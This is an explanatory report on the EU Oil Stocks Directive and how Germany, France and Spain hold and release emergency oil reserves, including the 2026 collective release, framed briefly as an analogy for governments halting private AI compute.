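# Central stockholding entities and national oil stocks laws in the EU, and what they suggest for halting private AI compute

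## What the 2009 directive requires and what it leaves to each state

Emergency oil stocks are reserves of crude oil and fuel that a state keeps, or makes companies keep, for use when ordinary supplies fail. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2009/119/EC* (2009), usually known as the Oil Stocks Directive, requires every member state to have stocks equal to 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is greater. A directive binds governments and not companies, so each state has to pass national law to put it into effect (called transposition). Some states have a public body that holds the oil, some place the duty on private oil companies, and others do both.

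A government that relies on companies to hold oil stocks has to decide in advance how it will quickly take control of oil it does not own. A state would face the same problem if it wanted the private owners of AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, to stop work at short notice. European governments have about a century of practice with oil, and a war in the Middle East in 2026 was their largest test so far.

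### Why states hold oil, and why the EU rewrote its rules

Britain introduced requirements on stockpiling fuel in 1917 and France followed in 1925, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Revision of the Emergency Oil Stock Legislation* (2008). The main argument for stocks is that the alternatives are weak. A country short of oil can switch to other fuels, but hardly at all in transport. It can pump more oil at home if it has spare capacity. It can cut demand with speed limits or driving bans, but these often save little or take time to work. Stored oil reaches the market sooner than any of these measures can take effect.

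In 1968, the European Communities required their members to hold stocks equal to 65 days' consumption of gasoline, middle distillates (chiefly diesel, heating oil and jet fuel) and fuel oil. They raised this to 90 days in 1972. After the oil price shock of 1973, the main industrialised importers signed the Agreement on an International Energy Programme, dated 18 November 1974, and founded the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA kept the 90-day figure but measured it against net imports, to allow for members that produced their own oil, particularly the United States. A country that exports more oil than it imports therefore has no obligation to hold stocks under the IEA rule. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the United States had no such obligation but held about 415 million barrels in its Strategic Petroleum Reserve. IEA members can also decide together, through the agency's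 Governing Board, to release oil onto the market, which is called a collective action.

For more than thirty years the IEA and EU systems ran side by side and counted stocks differently. The same oil could usually serve both duties, but not always. For example, the IEA accepted stocks of liquefied petroleum gas and bitumen, and the EU did not. The European Commission wanted the two systems to fit together, but still saw reasons to keep a separate European one. Some EU states were outside the IEA and unlikely to join soon, and a broken pipeline could leave one or two countries short without disturbing the world market enough for the IEA to act.

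In 2002 the Commission had proposed a bolder plan, which would have raised the minimum to 120 days and let the EU itself decide how to use the stocks, even when there was only a perceived risk of a shortage. It withdrew the plan after failing to convince the European Parliament and the Council. By 2008 national systems differed widely. Six member states relied entirely on stocks that companies had to hold, while in the rest a government or an agency held all or part. About 11% of emergency stocks were held as tickets, which are paid contracts that reserve another party's oil and give a right to buy it in a crisis.

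During the Commission's consultation, some governments and companies argued that only government ownership would guarantee that the oil was there when needed, while others argued that ownership did not matter. Publicly held oil made up 37% of IEA countries' stocks in 2007, but 56% of what they released after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. This is weak evidence for government ownership, since the 56% also reflects which barrels governments chose to offer.

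The directive left the dispute open by letting each government decide "independently and voluntarily", in the words of its preamble, how much oil the state or its agency should own.

### How much oil a state must hold

Article 3 of the directive requires each state to have, at all times, enough oil to replace its average net imports for 90 days or cover its average inland consumption for 61 days, whichever is greater. This oil makes up the state's emergency stocks, and it must be held in the EU for the state's benefit, whoever owns it. Both averages are in crude oil equivalent, a common unit into which the annexes convert diesel, petrol and other oil products.

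A country with net imports of 10,000 tonnes of oil a day and consumption of 14,000 must hold 900,000 tonnes, because 90 days of imports (900,000) exceed 61 days of consumption (854,000). If it finds oil at home and its net imports fall to 9,000 tonnes a day, 90 days of imports come to only 810,000 tonnes, so it must hold 854,000. The consumption rule applies once net imports fall below about 68% of consumption (61 divided by 90). It sets a minimum for oil producers, which might have to hold little or nothing under the IEA's rule alone.

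The country must then count its stocks, adjusting the tonnage as Annex III requires. It deducts 4% from crude oil for the part that refineries turn into naphtha, a feedstock for the chemical industry. For refined products, it chooses one of two methods and keeps to it for the whole calendar year. It can count only the main fuels (petrol, jet fuel, kerosene, diesel and heating oil, fuel oil) and multiply by 1.2, or count nearly all petroleum products and multiply by 1.065. Finally, it deducts 10% from the total.

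| What the state stores | What one tonne counts for | Tonnes needed to meet a duty of 900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864 | about 1,042,000 |
| Main fuels only | 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 | about 833,000 |
| Nearly all products | 1.065 × 0.9 = 0.9585 | about 939,000 |

A state that stores finished fuel can meet its duty with a fifth less tonnage than one that stores crude. Counting a broader range of products helps a state only if the less common ones add at least 13% to the tonnage of the main fuels.

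These factors are still in force. *Commission Implementing Directive (EU) 2018/1581* changed other parts of the calculation from January 2020. It removed a threshold in the treatment of naphtha that had made some states' duties jump from year to year, and it gave governments three more months to adjust to each year's new figures. Each year, states now use data from the year before last until the end of June, and data from the previous year after that. A state's duty in March 2026 was therefore based on 2024 data, which the war had not affected.

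States cannot count oil that is still in the ground, in pipelines, in rail cars, in tankers at sea, at filling stations or in military depots. Oil in refinery tanks counts even if the refinery uses it as working stock, so part of what a state reports may be oil that a company needs to keep its plant running.

### Who may hold it

Article 5 requires emergency stocks to be available and physically accessible at all times, wherever they are held, with arrangements for locating the oil and moving it to users in time to relieve a shortage. Article 6 requires each state to keep a continually updated register showing the depot or refinery where the oil is held, the quantity, the type of oil and the owner. The Commission can demand a full copy within 15 days, though the state may black out sensitive data on locations. The Commission may also review a state's preparations, and its reviewers then have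 a right of access to the storage sites.

Companies may mix emergency oil with their own commercial oil, even in the same tank. The European Commission recorded that most respondents to its consultation wanted to keep this practice because it makes replacing ageing fuel cheaper and keeps the stock close to the industry's pipelines and terminals. However, control then depends on bookkeeping, because an inspector looking at a full tank cannot tell how much of the oil is reserved for emergencies.

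Under Article 7, a state may set up at most one central stockholding entity, a body that buys, keeps and sells oil stocks. The entity must be non-profit and act in the general interest. It must continuously publish how much oil it can hold for companies, and it may charge them no more than the full cost of the service. It can hire companies to manage its stocks for a set period, but they may not pass the task on.

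Article 8 gives obligated companies, the oil companies that national law requires to hold stocks, a right to delegate at least part of that duty, which means meeting it with oil that someone else holds. They can delegate to the central entity at home, to a willing one in another member state, or to other companies at home or elsewhere in the EU. Every state involved must approve cross-border arrangements in advance. Since June 2023, companies and authorities have been able to handle those requests through XEOS, a web platform that the European Commission runs.

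Governments can limit how much of its stockholding obligation a company may delegate. If a state sets the limit below 30% (10% before the end of 2017), it must have a central entity, and that entity must accept enough of the obligation so that the company can delegate 30% in total. A state without a central entity therefore cannot set the limit below 30%. For example, a company that owes 50,000 tonnes must be able to delegate at least 15,000.

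The state has much more power in the other direction. Under Article 8(3) it may oblige a company to delegate at least part of its duty to the national entity, and the article sets no upper limit. A government can therefore move stockholding from companies to a central body without confiscating any oil. But this power suits planning rather than emergencies, because states must tell companies how they will calculate the duty at least 200 days before the period begins, and companies that want to use a central entity must choose it at least 170 days before.

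Delegation does not alter a state's obligations to the EU (Article 11), so if a company or its contractor turns out not to have the oil, the state itself falls short of the stocks it must hold.

### Creditors, bankruptcy and penalties

Privately owned oil is also exposed to claims by its owner's creditors. The directive deals with this in two ways, depending on who owns the oil.

A state can put some of its oil out of creditors' reach by committing itself, under Article 9, to hold "specific stocks". The state or its central entity must own these stocks, which must be refined products, not crude. The state chooses product categories that together cover at least 75% of inland consumption, and holds the same number of days' worth of each. It announces the commitment, which lasts at least a year, in the EU's Official Journal. Article 10 then requires "unconditional immunity from enforcement action",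 so no creditor can seize the oil. Where the oil shares a tank with other oil, nobody may move the reserved portion without written permission. The same barrels can also count towards the 90 or 61 days of stocks that the state must already hold.

Companies' own oil has no such immunity. Under Article 12(3), a state must exclude that oil from its figures if the oil is subject to a seizure order, or if its owner has gone bankrupt or come to an arrangement with creditors. This keeps the statistics accurate, but the state loses the oil from its count at a bad time and has to replace it.

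States that hold fewer than 30 days of specific stocks must keep at least a third of their obligation in refined products. The rule reflects the fact that crude is of little use to a country without the refineries to process it. In 2026, when Europe was mainly short of diesel and jet fuel, the Commission moved to tighten this rule. A draft described in PortNews' *EU plans to tie emergency oil reserves to diesel and jet fuel* (2026) would extend the one-third minimum to emergency reserves generally and could give armed forces temporary access to them. The proposal the Commission presented on 2 December would base minimum stocks of particular fuels on each state's own assessment of its risks, according to OilReview's *Єврокомісія запропонувала нові правила формування паливних резервів і захисту постачання нафтопродуктів* (2026). The 2009 rules still apply.

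Article 21 of the directive requires each state to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for breaches of its national rules. The directive sets no minimum fine and no common standard for penalising a company that sells its reserved oil at a profit.

### Article 20: how the oil comes out

A release is both the legal act that lets emergency stocks fall below the required level and the sale or use that follows. Article 20 governs releases, and its choice of verb matters at each step.

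The directive requires every state to have procedures that allow its authorities to release some or all of its stocks "quickly, effectively and transparently" in a major supply disruption, and to restrict consumption if necessary. Each state must also have contingency plans ready at all times. The directive then sets out three routes for releasing stocks.

The first follows a decision of the IEA's Governing Board. The states concerned *may* use their stocks to meet their obligations under that decision. A state that does so *shall* notify the Commission immediately. The Commission can then consult the Coordination Group, an advisory body of national representatives that it chairs, to assess the effect. The Commission *should* also recommend that member states release stocks or take equivalent measures, but only after consulting the group. The recommendation matters most for EU states outside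 the IEA, which have no obligation under the agency's decision. The preamble calls it "appropriate" for states to respond positively to such a recommendation but does not require them to.

The second route is for a shortage on which the IEA has not acted:

1. A member state asks for a consultation of the Coordination Group, or the Commission starts one itself. After a request the Commission must arrange it within 4 days, unless the state agrees to wait longer.
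2. The group examines the situation, and on that basis the Commission decides whether there is a major supply disruption.
3. If there is, the Commission *shall* authorise the release of some or all of the quantities that the states concerned have put forward.

The Commission can approve all or part of what a government offers, but it cannot make the government offer more.

The third route is for cases of particular urgency and local crises. A state *may* go below the minimum at once, by the amount immediately necessary for an initial response, and *shall* tell the Commission immediately how much it has released. High prices alone do not qualify, according to the preamble, but a gas supply failure that forces power plants to burn oil might.

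The European Commission summarises the rules more strictly on its website, saying that states should not withdraw stocks before a consultation unless the situation is very urgent. This summary fits the second route well but the first less so, because under the first route a state may act on the IEA's decision and the consultation can come after the state gives notice.

After a release by any route, the Commission sets a reasonable time for refilling the stocks, and a state may lawfully be below its minimum until that time runs out. Thirteen member states were below their minimums in July 2026, according to Eurostat figures in UA.News' *European Commission prepares changes to fuel reserve rules*. That year's releases probably explain this, but the count alone is not enough to tell lawful drawdowns from breaches.

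Article 20 requires member states to be able to release their emergency oil stocks, but it does not require them to do so. Each state decides whether to release its own stocks, subject to its obligations to the IEA. Under Article 5, a state must not obstruct oil that it stores for another member state once there is reason to use the emergency procedures. Article 20 also gives no one direct power over a company, so a government needs a national law to order an oil company to release its reserved stock by a set date.

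### The collective action of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The war nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed in 2025, around a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. On 11 March the IEA (2026) reported that exports through the strait had fallen below 10% of their earlier level and announced that its 32 members had agreed unanimously to release 400 million barrels. This was the sixth collective action since 1974, after those of 1991, 2005 and 2011 and two in 2022. The Business Times' *IEA announces record release of strategic stocks* reported that the two 2022 releases totalled 182.7 million barrels.

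The members then submitted national plans totaling 426 million barrels, according to a table the IEA (2026) published after the decision. Of these, 280 million were to come from public stocks, 119 million from stocks that companies held under a legal duty, and the rest from extra production. The agency described the split as provisional. Countries in Asia and Oceania were to start at once, and those in Europe and the Americas from the end of March, according to an IEA update (2026). Japan's prime minister had announced a release from both national and private reserves before the vote.

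The pledge set a total but no common deadline, and each country was to supply its oil over a period that suited its national circumstances. According to The Business Times, analysts warned in March that the daily rate of supply would matter at least as much as the total, because even 100 million barrels in a month would replace only 3.3 million of the roughly 20 million barrels a day that the war had cut off.

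By the autumn, diesel prices had reached records in many markets, and President Trump threatened to ban American diesel exports unless other countries released more. On 2 October the G7 governments promised 100 million barrels, with diesel first. JPMorgan analysts quoted in Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026) thought this was mostly a faster delivery of what the governments already owed under the March plan. When reporters asked how much each country would release, a Commission spokeswoman said this was up to the IEA, according to WAM's *European Commission welcomes G7 decision to release significant stocks* (2026).

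On 7 October, IEA members backed a faster release, and the Governing Board confirmed it on 15 October. Members had released about 330 million barrels by then, an average of 1.5 million a day since the pledge. The board agreed to speed up the remaining 100 million or so, including more than 20 million barrels of diesel as soon as possible. But it again left the timing to "national circumstances", as Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reported, so governments still decide the timing under their national laws. The last of the oil will reach the market at the end of February 2027, almost a year after the pledge, according to the IEA's November schedule, as summarised in Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* (2026).

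## Germany: a public corporation holds the whole stock

Germany assigns its entire stockholding duty to one public body, the Erdölbevorratungsverband (EBV, roughly "petroleum stockholding association") in Hamburg. Oil companies must belong to the EBV and pay for it, but since 1998 they have not had to hold emergency oil themselves. The government can therefore release oil without compelling a private owner. It still needs companies to buy the oil, and in 2026 almost a third of the crude on offer went unsold.

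### How the stock passed from companies to the EBV

Germany began in 1966 by requiring refiners and importers to store reserves at their own expense. A refinery always has oil in its tanks, so part of the duty costs it little, while an importer without a refinery has to buy and store oil it has no other use for. The Constitutional Court found in 1971 that the law lacked a hardship rule for independent importers. The Bundestag committee report *Bericht und Antrag des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft* then proposed letting independent importers build up their stocks in stages. Refiners would have to hold 90 days of stocks instead of 65, and importers that belonged to refining groups 70 days instead of 45.

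Parliament created the EBV in 1978. According to the EBV's *Mineralölpflichtbevorratung in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026), it did so because it was unclear whether the constitution allowed the state to make companies store oil without payment. In the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Erdölbevorratungsgesetzes* (2019), the federal government instead said the reason was that the old duty distorted competition. Both problems come from placing a public cost on individual companies, and a levy at the same rate for everyone deals with both.

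The EBV built up its stocks without confiscating anything. The 1978 law let companies offer it their compulsory stocks and the accompanying tanks, for sale or temporary use, at prices based on guidelines the EBV had already adopted. The transfer on 1 December 1978 covered 85% of what the EBV needed, and it bought the rest on the open market through tenders in 1979.

Refiners kept their own stockholding duty for another twenty years. The Bundestag committee's version of the 1978 law (*Erdölbevorratungsgesetz*) required the EBV to hold 65 days' worth of each main group of oil products and refiners to hold another 25. In 1987 parliament raised the EBV's requirement to 80 days and cut the refiners' to 15. Total stocks grew because refiners reduced theirs by less than the law allowed. On 15 April 1998 the EBV's requirement rose to 90 days and the refiners' duty ended.

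The EBV gives two reasons for the 1998 change: its own oil is fully available to its members at any time, and companies no longer had to file as many reports. The first reason is more important, since some of the oil refiners reported may have been working stock that they could not spare. Replacing the refiners' stockholding duty with public stock was expensive, because the EBV had to buy about 4 million tonnes of crude and products in 1998 to reach 90 days.

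### Members, levy and debt

The governing statute is the Bundestag's *Gesetz über die Bevorratung mit Erdöl und Erdölerzeugnissen* (ErdölBevG, 2012). Section 13 makes EBV membership compulsory for every business in the EU, Switzerland or Norway that imports petrol, diesel, light heating oil or jet fuel into Germany, or produces them there. The threshold is 25 tonnes a year, about one road tanker's load. Membership starts automatically with the first import or production, and a company cannot resign. It leaves only at the end of a calendar year in which it no longer meets the conditions.

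The law also covers fuel brought in by a company from outside those countries. The buyer who takes ownership of the fuel from that company becomes the EBV member. If the buyer is also from outside, the duty falls on the last depot operator from within those countries that took the fuel into storage in Germany. The EBV can therefore always charge someone based in those countries.

Members pay a levy on each tonne they import or produce, after deducting exports, fuel for seagoing ships and some oil that is processed further. The rate is the same for every member and every product. It equals the EBV's expected spending for the year divided by the tonnage on which members will have to pay. In March 2026 it was €3.56 a tonne, or about 0.3 cents per litre of fuel. An importer that brings in 100,000 tonnes and exports 20,000 pays €284,800 for the remaining 80,000.

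Members calculate what they owe each month and pay by the end of the month after next. If a member does not pay, the EBV issues a formal demand and can collect the money, with interest, under the rules for public debts. Oil traders show the levy as a separate item on their invoices, and drivers and households ultimately pay it in the price of fuel.

The levy covers running costs of about €300 million a year, mainly for storage and borrowing. At the end of 2025 the EBV held 19.7 million tonnes of crude oil equivalent, so keeping a tonne in reserve costs about €15 a year.

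The EBV bought its oil with loans. It borrowed about €2.5 billion for its first stocks and storage sites in 1978, and still owed about €2.1 billion at the end of 2025. That debt is about €107 per tonne of oil it holds, or roughly €15 a barrel, which is far below what oil has cost for many years. The law provides no public grants or direct state guarantees. However, only an act of parliament can dissolve the EBV, and the federal government would then take over any remaining debts, so lenders run little risk.

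The companies that pay also have a large influence on how the EBV is run. Members elect six people to its advisory board, three from refining companies and three from the other members. The economics ministry, the finance ministry and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, each send one more. The board appoints and supervises the two managers. Appointing, dismissing or instructing a manager takes 75% of the votes cast, or seven of nine if everyone votes, so the six industry members could not then do it alone. The ministry can also name up to two further members. The industry does not control releases, which the government decides.

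### What the EBV holds, and where

The EBV must hold at least 90 days of Germany's net imports, based on the average of the last three calendar years or on the last year alone if that is higher. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, an agency of the economics ministry, tells it the exact amount. At the end of 2025 the stock consisted of the following:

| Type of oil | Million tonnes of crude oil equivalent |
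|---|---|
| Crude oil | 10.8 |
| Diesel | 4.5 |
| Petrol | 1.7 |
| Light heating oil | 1.5 |
| Jet fuel | 1.2 |

Finished fuels make up about 45% of the stock. The EBV must meet at least 45% of its stockholding duty with them, compared with the minimum of one third in the ErdölBevG. It keeps most of its crude in salt caverns linked to refineries in northern Germany, and about three quarters of its finished fuel in above-ground tanks. It owns some of the caverns and two tank depots, and rents the rest of its storage space through public tenders.

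The EBV owns most of the oil. It may cover up to 10% of its duty by paying companies to reserve oil for it. It usually keeps its own fuel in tanks shared with other companies, and the depot operator keeps the fuel fresh by moving the other companies' oil through them. Section 6 of the ErdölBevG forbids removing the EBV's oil without its express permission and requires accounts that inspectors can check at any time, even when the oil is in a shared tank. The ministry can order the EBV to designate some of its finished fuel as specific stocks, which creditors cannot seize.

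Two further rules determine how quickly the oil can reach users. The EBV has divided Germany into five supply regions, and each must contain at least 15 days' worth of petrol and of diesel and heating oil, ready for immediate use. The EBV must also store its stock so that it can bring all the finished fuels into consumption within 90 days and all the crude within 150 days. These rules govern the physical arrangements and do not require the EBV to release any oil within those times.

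### Section 12: who can order a release

Section 12 of the ErdölBevG empowers the economics ministry to let the EBV hold less than the law normally requires. The ministry does this through an ordinance, a legal rule that a minister issues under powers from parliament. It may do so for any of six purposes:

1. to prevent an imminent disruption of energy supply or to end an existing one;
2. to counter a large and sudden fall in oil deliveries to Germany or another EU state, whether or not the IEA has acted;
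3. to meet obligations under a decision of the IEA's Governing Board;
4. to support other members of the IEA or the EU;
5. to respond at once in a case of particular urgency;
6. to deal with a local crisis.

The list closely follows Article 20 of the directive but adds solidarity with other countries as a separate purpose. The list does not include high prices. The third purpose matters most in practice because it lets the government release oil when Germany has no shortage. Deutschlandfunk's *Freigegebene nationale Ölreserve fast aufgebraucht* (2026) reports that in June 2026, during a release, the ministry insisted that Germany had enough energy.

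An ordinance under section 12 normally needs the consent of the Bundesrat. The fifth sentence of the section's first paragraph removes that requirement on the sole condition that the release lasts no more than six months. The ministry does not have to show urgency, and it can use the shorter procedure for any of the six purposes. The sentence also sets no limit on quantity, so a minister could in principle release a very large share of the stock without asking the federal states.

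The ministry has relied on this sentence for both of its recent releases under IEA decisions. The Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz's *Fünfte Verordnung über die Freigabe von Vorräten des Erdölbevorratungsverbandes* (4 March 2022) and the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Sechste Verordnung über die Freigabe von Vorräten des Erdölbevorratungsverbandes* (17 March 2026) both cite it. Each expired on 31 August of the same year, just under six months later.

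In German law, a release is the whole period in which the EBV may hold less than its normal minimum. The EBV must therefore both sell the oil and buy replacements within the six-month limit, unless the ministry issues a further ordinance with a later date for refilling. That ordinance also needs the Bundesrat's consent if it runs for more than six months.

The ministry must repeal a release as soon as the reason for it has gone, and it must inform the European Commission and the IEA of every release immediately.

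### From the ordinance to the tank

An ordinance does not move any oil. The one of March 2026 provides only that the EBV "can" temporarily hold smaller quantities. Several steps then follow:

1. The EBV divides the released oil among its members, taking account of how much each contributes to its costs. A member that pays 10% of the levy would receive about 15,000 tonnes out of a release of 150,000 tonnes of diesel.
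2. Each member can buy its share at the market price, pass all or part of it to another member, or decline it.
3. If oil is left over, the EBV can agree with the ministry to offer it to members again, either at market prices or through a tender.
4. The buyers collect the oil and sell it through their usual distribution channels.

According to the notes to a bill that the Bundestag published in September 2019, dividing a release among members is an act of public law, while selling the oil is an ordinary contract. A company therefore has a claim to its share of a release but no duty to buy it. Buyers pay the market price, so a refiner whose tanks are full gains nothing by buying more crude from the reserve.

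The rule on prices makes sense because if the EBV sold below the market price, its members could easily profit by reselling the oil, and companies would have less reason to build up their own stocks before a crisis. But the rule also lets companies decide how much oil is released, up to a maximum set by the state.

### Supplying named customers

Under a stronger power in section 12, the ministry can issue a release ordinance authorising the export control office to require that oil go to particular customers ahead of the companies that have paid for it. It may do so only as far as necessary to provide the public or public institutions with vital goods or services. The government's examples are hospitals, the police and fire services, which might need fuel for vehicles and emergency generators during a long power cut.

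In 2019 the federal government and the Bundesrat disagreed about what this power includes. At the time, the law allowed the office to oblige the EBV to "supply" these customers. The government proposed changing this to "make oil or oil products available" to them, and called the change purely editorial. The Bundesrat objected on 11 October 2019 and asked parliament to strike the change. It argued that the new wording removed a duty to deliver, that hospitals and similar users generally lack transport that would still work in a crisis, and that disaster protection authorities in the federal states would have to organise deliveries instead.

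In a reply that the Bundestag published on 30 October 2019, the government based its argument on the history of the clause. Parliament had introduced the word "supply" in 1975, when oil companies held the stocks and could deliver fuel themselves, so an order to supply a hospital made sense. Parliament copied the word into the law of 1978, and refiners still held part of the stock until 1998. The EBV has tanks and caverns but no distribution system. The government thought it disproportionate to make members pay for one, and argued that since 1998 "supply" could only have meant "make available". It added that, in a crisis, designated authorities in the federal states have to identify customers such as hospitals.

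The government kept the change in its bill, arguing that it makes no practical difference because the EBV had no duty to deliver under the old text either. The Bundesrat's practical point still holds, because the trucks and delivery staff stayed with the companies when Germany moved the stock to a public owner. The state can now decide more easily who gets the oil, but it needs private companies to deliver it. To order a company to deliver fuel, it would need a different legal basis, such as the Energy Security Act.

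### The releases of 2018, 2022 and 2026

The EBV first released stocks during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, and did so again after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and during the Libyan crisis of 2011. There have been four releases since then:

| Start | Reason | What the EBV could release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2018 | Low water on the Rhine | 70,000 tonnes of petrol, 150,000 of diesel, about 56,000 of jet fuel |
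| March 2022 | IEA decision after Russia's attack on Ukraine | 289,000 tonnes of crude and, in crude equivalent, 95,000 of diesel and 50,000 of heating oil |
| 19 March 2026 | IEA decision during the Iran war | 400,000 tonnes of crude, 150,000 of diesel, 50,000 of jet fuel |
| 22 October 2026 | Remainder of the March pledge | Any mix, as stocks may fall from 90 to 82 days |

The 2018 release is the only one in the EBV's history that did not follow a decision by IEA members. Germany had enough oil, but after a long drought, barges could carry very little of it along the middle and upper Rhine. According to the EBV's *Unterstützung für die Mineralölversorgung entlang des Rheins* (2018), the ministry issued its ordinance on 24 October and the release began two days later. It covered only depots in certain areas, which section 12 allows for local disruptions. The rule on regional storage helped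 because fuel was already in tanks near the places that barges could not supply.

In March 2026 the ministry also acted quickly. The German ordinance took effect eight days after IEA members agreed on collective action on 11 March. But it allowed the EBV to sell only 600,000 tonnes, or about 4.5 million barrels. Germany's share of the IEA pledge was 4.9%, or about 19.5 million barrels, so even a complete sale would have provided less than a quarter of that share.

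Companies bought about 470,000 of the 600,000 tonnes, according to the Reuters journalist Hansen in *Bundesrat macht Weg für Freigabe weiterer Ölreserven frei*. They took all of the diesel and jet fuel but only about 270,000 of the 400,000 tonnes of crude, because their storage was still well filled. Until the law changed in 2012, the EBV could release only finished products. It can now offer crude as well, but only refiners can use crude, and in this case they had enough. In June the ministry had told the broadcaster ARD that the market had taken everything except small remainders, but if the October figures are correct, more than a fifth of the total went unsold.

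The ordinance expired on 31 August, and the government did not issue a new one until the G7 agreement of 2 October. By October, IEA members had released more than three quarters of what they had pledged. Germany was well behind that pace because its government had authorised only a small first release. Neither public ownership of the stock nor resistance from oil companies caused the delay.

Reports differ on how far behind Germany was. Hansen reported from government papers that 3.5 million barrels counted towards the pledge and about 16 million remained. A week later, the ministry told the news agency dpa that Germany had released 6 million barrels and still owed 13.5 million (dpa-AFX, *Bundesregierung gibt weiteren Teil der Ölreserve frei*, 2026). Deutschlandfunk (2026) also reported 6 million, but it relied on the same ministry statement, so it does not independently support the figure.

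The lower figure is the better measure of what companies bought under the March ordinance. It matches the 470,000 tonnes, whereas 6 million barrels is more than the ordinance allowed the EBV to sell in total. The dpa-AFX report also wrongly treats Germany's 19.5 million barrels as part of the 100 million that the G7 promised in October, rather than the 400 million that the IEA pledged in March.

The October ordinance fits the ministry's figures slightly better. Eight days of a 90-day stock is roughly 13 or 14 million barrels, close to the 13.5 million that the ministry said was outstanding. The EBV can sell oil above its legal minimum without an ordinance, and such sales are a possible explanation for the difference of 2.5 million barrels.

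The second release of 2026 took longer to authorise than the first. The Bundesrat consented on 16 October, the ordinance appeared in the official gazette on 21 October, and it took effect the next day, 20 days after the G7 agreement. Economics minister Katherina Reiche had said on 2 October that the G7 plan included a substantial release of diesel within the first 20 days, according to dpa-AFX's *Reiche* (2026).

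The ministry needed the Bundesrat's consent only if the release was to last more than six months. The IEA's schedule ends in February 2027, so the sales themselves could have fitted within that limit. The government probably wanted a longer period to give the EBV more time to rebuild its stocks.

The new ordinance also drops the fixed quantities for each product that the earlier ones set, so the EBV can choose what to offer as the market changes. It planned to start with diesel and heating oil, for which demand was strong, and to offer crude later. This flexibility makes it less likely that oil will go unsold as it did in the spring, when companies bought all the diesel but left a third of the crude. The members can still decline to buy, however, and when the Bundesrat gave its consent, it was unclear whether they would buy all the oil the EBV could now sell.

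## France and Spain: companies owe the stock and a joint body holds part of it

In France and Spain, oil companies still owe emergency stocks to the state, as German refiners did until 1998. A central stockholding entity in each country holds part of these stocks for the companies and charges them for it. French companies transfer at least 56% of their stockholding duty to the central entity, and most of the oil it holds for them belongs to a company that the fuel distributors jointly own. Spanish companies keep up to 50 days of stocks themselves, and a corporation supervised by the energy ministry holds at least another 42 days' worth.

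The two governments also release oil in different ways. France orders the distributors' joint company to lend or sell fuel. Spain usually lowers the amount companies must hold and expects them to sell the difference. In the spring of 2026, French distributors borrowed little of the oil on offer. Spain measured its release by the number of days of required stock, not by barrels sold.

### What a French company owes

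France has required oil companies to hold stocks since 1925, and it kept that duty when it opened up its oil market in 1992. The energy code now places the duty on companies that sell taxed oil products in France or supply fuel to aircraft, according to the IEA's *France's legislation on oil security*. Article L. 642-4 of the code sets the national minimum at a quarter of the previous year's net imports. The government requires more of each company, which must hold stocks equal to 29.5% of the fuel it put on the French market the year before, or about 108 days of sales.

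The 29.5% figure comes from François Boussagol, who heads the distributors' joint company, SAGESS. He explained the system to two parliamentary committees on 8 April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 72*, 2026).

Authorised warehouse keepers, which may store fuel before paying tax on it, can delegate either 56% or 90% of their stockholding obligation to the Comité professionnel des stocks stratégiques pétroliers (CPSSP, the professional committee for strategic oil stocks) and hold the rest themselves. All other companies must delegate all of it. For example, a warehouse keeper that sold a million cubic metres last year must cover 295,000 cubic metres of stocks. It can hold either 129,800 or 29,500 of that itself and pay the CPSSP to cover the rest.

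At the hearing, the deputy Philippe Juvin asked why any company would choose to hold 44% itself. Boussagol replied that delegation spreads the costs across all distributors, protects each of them from swings in the oil price and takes the stock off their balance sheets. The 44% option might still suit a refiner, whose tanks always contain oil anyway.

Companies report their stocks to the energy minister every month, and in real time during an emergency. A company that falls short can receive a fine equal to the value of the missing oil (Article L. 642-10). At the October 2026 market price of about €1.10 a litre before tax, the fine for a shortfall of 10,000 cubic metres of diesel would be about €11 million. Having SAGESS hold the same amount costs about €310,000 a year, so a company would expect to save money by cheating only if it thought it was very unlikely to be caught. Because the fine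 is based on missing oil, it offers no obvious way to punish a company that has its oil but refuses to release it.

### SAGESS, the company that owns most of the French stock

France set up SAGESS (Société anonyme de gestion des stocks de sécurité) in 1988, after the older system had failed. For several months that year, distributors together held less oil than the law required. New fuel retailers lacked the storage of established companies, and 90 days of stock tied up a lot of money. The industry ministry pushed the distributors to form a joint company that would own the oil and spread the cost among them.

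Since 1993, the CPSSP has acted as an intermediary between the distributors and SAGESS. It takes on the stockholding duties that distributors delegate and has SAGESS meet most of them. It covers the rest with tickets, which Boussagol called "paper stocks", bought from other owners of oil in France and elsewhere in Europe. In 2025 SAGESS held 78% of French strategic stocks. It stored 16 million cubic metres at about 80 sites, including refineries, fuel depots and underground caverns.

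About forty distributors own SAGESS, including oil companies, supermarket chains and independents. Their shareholdings change each year in line with their stockholding duties. Shareholders fill all 13 voting seats on the board, while three government departments attend without a vote. But the state approves the company's statutes, and only the energy directorate (DGEC) can order it to release oil. According to French Business Law's *Article 1655 quater of the French General Tax Code*, SAGESS loses its special tax treatment if it takes up any other activity, and shareholders need ministers' permission to sell their shares.

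SAGESS charges its costs to the CPSSP without a margin, and the CPSSP bills the distributors. In 2025 the total was just under €500 million, or about 0.75 cents per litre of fuel sold. Storage rent made up 75% of this, financing 23.5% and administration 1.5%. Holding a cubic metre of oil costs about €31 a year, or roughly €37 a tonne. This is more than twice the figure for the German EBV, although the two bodies hold slightly different mixes of oil. SAGESS owns no tanks and rents storage through competitive tenders. Some of its oil is in refineries, so part of the rent probably goes to its own shareholders.

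Boussagol maintained that distributors bear the cost and that the charge is a payment for a service. The deputy Jean-Philippe Tanguy called it a tax on consumers and pointed out that suppliers list it separately on airports' fuel bills. Tanguy is probably right that consumers end up paying, since every distributor faces much the same charge and can add it to its prices.

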